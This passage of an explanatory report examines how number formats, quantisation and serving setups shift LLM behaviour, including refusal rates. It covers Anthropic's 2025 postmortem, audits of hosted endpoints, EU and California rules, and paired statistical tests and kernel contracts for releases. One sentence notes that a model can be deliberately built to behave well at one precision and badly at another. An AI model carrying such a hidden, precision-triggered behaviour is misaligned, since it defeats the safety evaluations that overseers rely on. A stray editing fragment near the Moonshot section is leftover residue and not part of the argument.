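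The choice of cache format may make little difference to benchmark results. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares two cache formats with the same 4-bit weights and finds a median recovery over 35 benchmarks of 99.52% with FP8 and 99.36% with NVFP4.

### A numerical fault in Anthropic's servers

Number formats can also cause problems in a service that has not quantised anything further. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic serves Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. One fault sent requests to servers meant for much longer texts. Another, a misconfiguration on the TPU servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

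The third fault involved mixed-precision arithmetic on TPUs. It began with a change to the code that picks each token from the model's probabilities, rather than to the weights. The models calculated these probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works in FP32, and the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) converted some operations to FP32 to save time. Two operations that should have agreed on the most likely token could therefore disagree, and the software sometimes dropped that token from consideration.

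In a simplified example, the leading token has a probability of 0.4512, which rounds to about 0.45117 in BF16. One operation finds the highest probability in FP32 and gets 0.4512. A second operation keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that high. The leading token's BF16 probability is slightly lower, so the software discards it.

In this example, the token would disappear however large its lead over the other tokens. The earlier theory that a wide margin protects a decision from small numerical changes holds only if the software then selects the token correctly. A fault in the selection step could remove even a refusal with a 98% chance of being chosen.

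Anthropic noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to fix the precision mismatch and removed the workaround. This exposed a compiler bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour also depended on whether debugging tools were switched on.

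Anthropic deployed the new code on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). On 4 September it removed the code from Claude Haiku 3.5, the only model on which it confirmed the bug, and on 12 September it removed the code from Opus 3, after users reported similar problems. The fault lasted about ten days on Haiku 3.5 and may have lasted two and a half weeks on Opus 3. Anthropic then switched to an exact method and moved some additional operations to FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency.

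Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and a trial release to a small group, but these did not catch the degradation users were reporting. It blames noisy evaluations and Claude's tendency to recover from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms.

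Rare faults are hard to detect from an average score. The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even if it had ruined all of those answers, a benchmark score would have fallen by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error of about two points on a 500-question test with a score of 70%.

The postmortem gives no figures for refusals or other safety behaviour, so there is no evidence that the fault made Claude less safe. It does show that a model can pass a developer's safety evaluations while some users receive output produced by faulty arithmetic.

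### Checking an endpoint against the original weights

Several companies often sell access to the same open-weight model, each through its own endpoint, the address to which customers send requests. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin devised a statistical test of whether an endpoint's replies match those of the published weights:

1. The auditor sends 20 to 25 prompts to the endpoint and to a private copy of the model, and collects about ten randomly sampled replies per prompt from each.
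2. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions where both have the same character.
3. The auditor compares how alike replies are within each set and between the two sets.
4. The auditor repeats the calculation with two sets that both come from the original model, to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

With $k$ for the similarity of two replies, $P$ for the original and $Q$ for the endpoint, the measure is

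$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(P, P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Q, Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(P, Q)]$$

Suppose two replies from the original model match at 30% of positions on average, two replies from the endpoint match at 36%, and a reply from the original matches one from the endpoint at 30%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.06. If the endpoint runs the original model with the same settings, the true distance is zero.

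In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine providers, covering four Llama models. They flagged 11 (35%) as different from the published weights in both FP32 and FP16. The providers and models are now two years out of date, but researchers still use the test and compare new tests with it.

Gao and colleagues did not trace any of the 11 differences to precision. Only two providers disclosed changes that could alter a model's replies. One of them, Together, mentioned quantisation, but all its tested endpoints passed, so either they were not quantised or the test failed to detect it. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together. In simulations with ten replies per prompt, the test detected quantised and watermarked models 77% of the time in the median case. It was less sensitive when it compared characters instead of tokens, as it had to in the audit.

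Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Their replies varied less than the original model's, which different sampling settings could explain as easily as low precision.

The test can also flag a provider that runs the original weights. Many providers add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's message. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added such prompts to unaltered models, and Gao and colleagues' test wrongly rejected the models 67% of the time. Some of the 11 flagged endpoints may therefore have been serving the original weights with a system prompt added.

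Wang and colleagues' own test offers a model several tools that do the same job and records which it picks. This choice is less sensitive to added prompts, and the false-alarm rate falls to 7%. The test also distinguished all 630 pairs of different models they tried. That helps establish which model a provider runs, but distinguishing two different models is much easier than distinguishing the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of one model.

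### Moonshot's checks on Kimi K2

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, has an advantage over other auditors because it can compare vendors with its own service. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* focuses on tool calls, in which a model uses another program, for example to run a search. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the check replays Moonshot's prompts and compares when each version calls a tool and what the call contains.

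Moonshot ran this check on several services offering Kimi K2 Thinking on 15 November 2025. Its standard service made 1,958 tool calls, its Turbo service made 1,984, and the version hosted by Fireworks made 1,703. Every call was correctly formed, but the Fireworks version made 13% fewer than Moonshot's standard service. Some variation is normal because the replies were randomly sampled, but this gap is about ten times the one between Moonshot's two services. The counts are not enough to determine whether precision, prompt formatting or something else caused it.

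text's absence of any, so none needed fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Moonshot has traced some other differences to configuration errors. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the odd benchmark scores users sent in came from the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot then enforced the correct settings on its own service, but tests of other providers still showed differences. It calls these differences widespread but doesn't say what share of vendors they affect. Moonshot also competes with these vendors for customers, so an independent count would be more persuasive.

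Prompt formatting is another known cause. An engineer ran Moonshot's check on vLLM and found failed tool calls. The main advice in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* was to use a version of the model with an updated chat template, which does not change the precision. A chat template is the file that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads.

Moonshot's newer set of checks includes the AIME 2025 mathematics competition because long answers can expose cache bugs and quantisation losses that short tests miss. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so few customers are likely to repeat it every time a provider updates its software.

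### Routing services

A routing service gives customers one address for many models and passes each request to one of several providers. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) studied the best-known one, OpenRouter. They asked eight open-weight models to classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence, at temperature zero. The requests went to 33 providers.

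Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences received the same label in all 100 repetitions, but on the researchers' own hardware the labels were perfectly reproducible. Over 100 repetitions, even rare changes can produce a figure as low as 26%. If each label had a 1.3% chance of differing from the usual one, only about 27% of sentences would get 100 matching labels.

For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within individual providers rather than from switching between them. This could happen because batch sizes change, or because a provider runs the same model on several kinds of chip or at several precisions. Higton and colleagues conclude that reproducibility depends on the whole hosting environment, but their figures do not isolate the effect of precision.

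In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) sent 96 requests, such as "Name a sound", four times each to 96 OpenRouter endpoints for 13 open models and compared the one-word answers. Each request went to a chosen provider, so the results can be counted by endpoint. Answers from 22 endpoints (23%) differed significantly from those of other providers of the same model. All but four of the 96 endpoints still resembled the claimed model more than any of 93 other models.

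Parikh found likely causes for some of the differences:

- Reasoning settings: DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before nearly every answer at 11 of its 15 endpoints, never at three and on 38% of requests at one. An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 gave answers consistent with the claimed model running with reasoning switched off.
- Added text: 19 of 95 endpoints billed for more input tokens than other providers did for the same message, which points to a hidden prompt or a different chat template.
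- A different model: an endpoint listed as Llama 4 Maverick in FP8 identified itself as Google's Gemma 4 and charged for exactly the number of tokens that Gemma 4 would use. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official FP8 release, but did not address the token counts. On the day of the audit, four out of ten ordinary requests for Llama 4 Maverick went to this endpoint.

This list omits precision, even though many providers declare it. OpenRouter labels some endpoints as BF16, FP8, FP4 or INT4 and leaves the precision of others unstated. The Maverick case also shows that a declared precision does not guarantee which model is running or what format it runs in.

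### Why the cause usually stays hidden

*KBF* (2026) provides a third count. It tested platforms that resell access to models, using questions at the limits of each model's knowledge. Most of its flags were on Claude endpoints, and Claude's weights are not public.

| Audit | Endpoints tested | Flagged as different | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 | 11 (35%) | Published weights |
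| Parikh | 96 | 22 (23%) | Other providers of the same model |
| *KBF* | 28 | 7 (25%) | Reference replies |

The three shares measure different things, though they look similar. Parikh's comparison would miss a change that all providers of a model had made, such as serving it in FP8. A more sensitive test would flag more endpoints in any of the three audits, because two correct kernels can produce different text from the same weights.

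An outside test measures only the replies, and many causes can shift them in similar ways. An auditor with the original weights could make an 8-bit and a 4-bit copy and see which one the endpoint resembles more. But two 4-bit files can behave differently, as the safety tests showed, and an added system prompt could change the replies more than the rounding does. Outsiders cannot try this comparison on closed models because they do not have the weights.

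The clues that explained some of Parikh's cases do not help identify the precision a model runs at. The number of tokens billed revealed hidden prompts and substituted models, but quantising a model does not change the count for a given prompt. Reasoning settings are visible in the length of the output. A low price may hint at a compressed model, but providers have many other ways to cut costs.

*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that the quality gap between providers of the same model depended on the task and changed over time. An auditor who sees a difference one week may not be able to reproduce it the next. Anthropic's engineers had this problem even with full access to their own servers.

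Safety behaviour can also differ between backends that serve a model under the same name. *The name is not the model* describes a case on one routing service, with 100 trials, in which the safety of the outcome depended on which backend received the request. The paper presents this as proof that such failures occur, not as an estimate of how common they are, and does not claim that the backends used different weights. If the cause lies outside the weights, the safety result could differ even if a provider proved that it runs the right weight file.

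## Testing and reporting the configuration that is served

A provider knows which number format, engine and chips it uses, so it can run safety tests on that configuration and publish the details. Rules in the European Union and California now require some developers to document and assess their models. But the most relevant provisions are worded in general terms, and it is unclear whether a developer must repeat its tests after compressing a model.

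### What the rules require

EU rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models.

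The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats evaluation as part of a model's whole life cycle, not only a step before release. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the chapter as also requiring tests to match the model's "expected use context". The summary's examples are computing time, rate limits, supporting software, tools, fine-tuning and prompts. They do not include number formats or inference engines, but a developer that plans to serve a model in INT4 could still reasonably read the requirement as a duty to test it in INT4.

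The chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and not to AI systems. A hosting company that quantises another developer's open weights may therefore have no duty under it. The transparency chapter applies more widely, and its signatories commit to keeping their model documentation up to date and to informing companies that want to build on the model (European Commission, 2025).

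California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). An analysis for the California Legislature says that developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report before deploying a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer could argue that a quantised model is substantially modified because almost every weight changes, or that it is not because quantisation involves no new training and usually lowers benchmark scores only slightly. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification", a similar phrase that the law uses for changes to a developer's safety framework.

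Even a new report might not state the precision. DLA Piper lists six items that a report must include at minimum: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and output types, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise the steps they took under their safety frameworks. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows all developers to redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. A provider could plausibly treat its serving software as a trade secret.

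Comparisons of what developers disclose have focused on matters other than the precision at which models are served. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' reports on dangerous-capability tests, covering 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It followed the Code's examples and recorded details such as flexible token limits in cyber tests, but it does not show whether developers tested the models at the precision they served. NVIDIA's documentation for Nemotron 3 Ultra is more informative about precision, because it lists the format of each part of the model and compares both chip modes with BF16.

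### Ferrara's proposal

In an opinion article, Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the build tested, meaning that particular version of the model. A developer may test a model in 16 bits and release a version several times smaller, while regulators and customers rely on the original result. He asks that every evaluation state the precision and configuration tested, which would take very little effort. He also wants developers to retest quantised builds with open-ended questions in several languages, because refusal and multiple-choice checks missed stereotyped answers in his tests.

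The refusal tests described earlier support his main argument. Two 4-bit versions of Qwen3-4B fulfilled 19% and 11% of the same harmful requests, so even "Qwen3-4B in 4 bits" does not identify what an evaluator tested.

As noted earlier, Ferrara is wrong that precision labels understate compression by a factor of three to 14. The measurements in *QuantiBias* show how far each label is off:

| Build | Label | Measured bits per weight | Excess over label | Reduction from 16 bits |
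|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4-bit | 5.24 | 31% | 3.1× |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4-bit | 4.90 | 23% | 3.3× |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2-bit | 2.79 | 39% | 5.7× |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2-bit | 2.22 | 11% | 7.2× |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1-bit | 1.13 | 13% | 14.2× |

His factor, in the last column, is the reduction from 16 bits. The labels in this table are off by at most 39%, but they are too vague for a safety report. Ferrara measured precision by dividing the total size of the weights by the number of parameters, which anyone with the file can do. This average does not show that a build can mix formats. The 2-bit Qwen build uses nine, with 2.14 bits per weight in its main processing layers, 3.55 in attention and 4.53 in the output layer. A useful report would therefore give both the average and the format of each part.

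Developers can deliberately build a model that behaves well at one precision and badly at another, which is another reason to test the version that users receive.

### Objections from cost and small average effects

Testing every combination of format, engine and chip would be expensive, as the earlier count of 60 runs showed. The average effect is also often tiny. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), a team at Amazon, ran versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions using vLLM:

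| Change from the BF16 baseline | Change in accuracy | Questions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None (same set-up run again) | +0.02 points | 1.3% |
| One GPU, not eight | +0.01 | 2.4% |
| A100 chips, not H100 | +0.14 | 2.7% |
| INT8 (W8A8) | −0.02 | 7.5% |
| 8-bit cache and attention, original weights | −0.79 | 9.0% |
| INT4 (W4A16) | −1.73 | 12.6% |

For INT8, the loss is indistinguishable from zero. If every INT8 conversion were this good, repeating a full set of safety tests for each release would be hard to justify.

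In the same experiments, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57.2% in BF16 but only 17.7% in W4A16. Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in vLLM, because the same W4A16 file lost much less accuracy in a spot check on the Transformers library. Testing only the 16-bit model on vLLM, or only the quantised model on Transformers, would have missed this failure.

Small losses on benchmarks are also weak evidence that refusal is unchanged. In nine quantised versions that Kadadekar tested, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points although quality scores held up. A change of software may have caused part of that fall, but the cause matters less than the result to a provider choosing what to release, because users receive the weights and the software together.

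Testing is also less work than the full count suggests, since a provider only has to test the configurations it serves. A quick screen could reduce the work further. Kadadekar's check on the wording of refusals, described earlier, classed 23 of 45 quantised versions as low risk, and none of those 23 was among the ten dangerous or borderline versions. With only ten such cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%, and a provider would have to recalibrate the screen for its own software before relying on it.

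Kübler and colleagues suggest shortening the test in a different way, by dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness on 12,032 exam questions and found 5,604 whose result never changed. Removing such questions nearly halved the test but kept 86% of the flips caused by INT4 weights and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache. The ten extra runs reduce the total amount of testing only if the developer tests many versions. Shortening a refusal test this way would also make the overall flip rate look higher than it is, because the remaining prompts would be mostly borderline.

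### A test procedure

The experiments in earlier sections suggest a procedure that a provider could follow before each release:

1. The evaluator fixes the prompts and decoding settings. This includes the system prompt, chat template, date, temperature and token limit, and the evaluator checks that both configurations receive exactly the same tokens.
2. The evaluator runs the 16-bit baseline and the served configuration natively. The served run uses the production kernels, chips, cache format and batch sizes, with other requests arriving as they would in normal use.
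3. The evaluator compares the two verdicts on each prompt and counts the changes in each direction. Someone then reads the replies behind the changes, since many apparent flips can be scoring errors.
4. The evaluator repeats both runs, restarting the servers in between, to measure how many verdicts change when nothing else does.
5. The provider publishes the results with enough detail for someone else to reproduce them.

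The token limit in the first step can matter more than precision. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on GSM8K with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Nearly all of the replies under the eight-token limit stopped before reaching an answer. In a refusal test, a low limit can cut off a reply before it is clear whether the model is complying.

Production batch sizes matter because the aim is to test the service as deployed. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape and colleagues sent one request at a time so that batching would not obscure the differences between engines. That was right for a study of causes, but a test of the service done this way would miss any effect of batching on users.

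If the served configuration behaves differently from the baseline, the evaluator can help to find the cause by running the quantised weights on the baseline's engine, as far as that engine supports them. If the change in refusals appears in this third run too, the weights are the likely cause. If it appears only on the production system, the cause is more likely to be the software, settings or chips.

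### A worked example

Suppose a 16-bit model refuses 450 of 500 harmful prompts. The served INT4 version complies with 12 prompts that the original refused and refuses 4 that the original answered. It therefore refuses 442, and the refusal rate falls from 90.0% to 88.4%.

Treating the two rates as separate samples gives a standard error of about 2.0 points, so the loss looks like noise. But both versions answered the same prompts, and 484 of the 500 verdicts did not change. McNemar's test uses only the other 16. If quantisation had no overall effect on refusal, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

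$$p = 2\sum_{k=12}^{16}\binom{16}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{16} = 2 \times \frac{2517}{65536} \approx 0.08$$

This result is suggestive but not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. With the same proportions in 1,000 prompts, there would be 24 losses and eight gains. The net loss would still be 1.6 points, but $p$ would be about 0.007, making chance a poor explanation.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of the test, which looks only for changes for the worse and so halves these values. The result for 500 prompts would then be 0.04, below the threshold. A one-sided test is reasonable if the evaluator decides in advance to look only for lost refusals, but it would miss the increase in refusals that some quantised models show. An evaluator who chose between the two versions after seeing the data could pick the one that gave the verdict they preferred.

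The range of possible losses is more useful than the $p$ value alone. Using the paired standard error given earlier, $\sqrt{b+c}/n$, the 95% range for the loss is about zero to 3.2 points with 500 prompts and 0.5 to 2.7 points with 1,000. The 500-prompt test cannot rule out a loss of three points, so it does not show that the served version is as safe as the original.

Repeated runs help to interpret the 16 changes. If two runs of the baseline also differ on 11 prompts, six one way and five the other, most of the 16 changes may be ordinary variation. The imbalance between losses and gains is then the main evidence of a real effect. Two runs of the same 500 prompts are not equivalent to one run of 1,000 different prompts, because the same borderline prompts would probably flip again. Counting them twice would make the result look far more certain than it is.

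Evaluators also run several tests at once, which makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 separate comparisons and no real effects, about one would fall below 0.05 by chance. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine the results:

- The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all the tests. It works best when quantisation does a little damage everywhere.
- The max-drop test takes the test with the strongest evidence of a loss and uses simulation to work out how often chance alone would produce one as strong. It is better at finding damage confined to one area, such as refusals in a single language.
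- Fisher's method combines the separate $p$ values and falls between the other two.

They flag a model if any of the three tests detects a loss. With a threshold of 0.05 for each test, the chance of a false alarm is at most 15%.

### Kernel contracts as a release rule

A statistical test can detect a change, but someone still has to decide how much change is acceptable. Wu and Xu propose that developers write this down in advance as a kernel contract, which limits how far a candidate configuration may differ from a trusted reference. Each limit applies to particular types of traffic, such as medical questions or long prompts, and specifies what to do if the candidate exceeds it.

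The limits can cover the model's probabilities, its behaviour (including refusal rates), its speed, and the records the system keeps. A minor breach is logged, a more serious one blocks the release or sends the affected type of traffic to a safer kernel, and the most serious returns all traffic to the reference configuration.

Wu and Xu tested a contract on seven configurations of Qwen2.5-7B. One of its clauses concerns the probabilities that the candidate and the reference give to the same tokens. It allows them to differ by more than about 5% on average for no more than 15% of the prompts in each type of traffic. The table gives the share of prompts over that limit for four of the configurations:

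| Candidate | All 500 prompts | High-stakes topics | Long prompts | Small margins | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FP16 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Release |
| vLLM, BF16, batches of 50 | 9.4% | 13.2% | 15.2% | 27.4% | Send affected traffic to FP16 |
| Transformers, BF16 | 11.4% | 16.3% | 19.0% | 33.9% | Send affected traffic to FP16 |
| Transformers, simulated FP8 weights | 46.8% | 58.1% | 46.8% | 90.3% | Return to the reference |

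Both BF16 configurations pass when the clause covers all the prompts together, but they fail on the 62 small-margin prompts, where a change is most likely to alter the answer. Checking each type of traffic separately therefore finds a problem that checking only the average would miss.

The developer first tests a candidate on a fixed set of prompts. The candidate then processes copies of live requests without sending its replies to users, which exposes it to real batch sizes. Next, it serves a small share of traffic, and finally all of it. Automatic checks run throughout, and the system returns to the reference if the candidate exceeds its limits.

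Wu and Xu's thresholds are only illustrative. They measured only the first token that one model generated after each of 500 short prompts, and their example contract has no clause on refusals. A limit strict enough to restrict ordinary BF16 would also reject most INT4 models, so a contract for quantised models should put more weight on behaviour than on small shifts in probability.

A refusal clause could use the paired counts from the worked example and allow release only if the 95% range rules out a net loss of more than two points. The INT4 version would fail with either 500 or 1,000 prompts, because the ranges extend to losses of 3.2 and 2.7 points respectively. A version with eight losses and eight gains in 500 prompts would pass, because its range extends only to a loss of 1.6 points. A small, inconclusive test would not be enough for release under this rule, so the developer would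 have a reason to run a larger one.

The fallback for a 4-bit model, its 16-bit reference, needs about four times as much memory for its weights, and the provider has to keep that capacity available. To send small-margin prompts to a safer kernel, the provider has to estimate the margin before the model answers, which may mean running the reference as well. Wu and Xu suggest comparing only a sample of live requests to limit the overhead of checks. The reference also needs its own safety tests, because agreement with an unsafe reference does not show that the served model is safe.

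### What to report

Reporting has not kept up with these methods. Most papers that run models locally and release no code don't name the engine they used. The table below combines the fields recommended in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, *QuantiBias*, and Wu and Xu's contracts with the results of the procedure above.

| Area | Details to report |
|---|---|
| Weights | Exact file and revision, conversion method, calibration data, measured bits per weight, format of each part |
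| Arithmetic | Precision of activations and key-value cache, kernels that the engine actually selected |
| Software | Engine and version, attention kernel, caching, any default settings that affect replies |
| Hardware | Chip model, number of chips and how they share the model |
| Traffic | Batch sizes, prompt lengths, number of simultaneous requests |
| Prompts and decoding | System prompt, chat template, temperature, token limit, share of replies that reached the limit |
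| Scoring | Judge or scoring program, its version, results of any human checks |
| Results | Refusals lost and gained in each test, ranges of uncertainty, changes between repeated runs |

Most of these details are easy to record because the provider's systems already hold them. The kernel is an exception, since it may appear only in a debugging log. Wu and Xu also recommend storing fingerprints (short codes computed from a file's contents) of the weights, the serving software and the contract at each release. If behaviour gets worse, engineers can then tell which of the three changed.

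Some providers will not want to publish everything, because details of their software could help competitors or attackers. They could publish the precision, engine and paired results, and give the full record to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could then rerun the test on the same configuration, which an outsider who sees only the replies cannot do.
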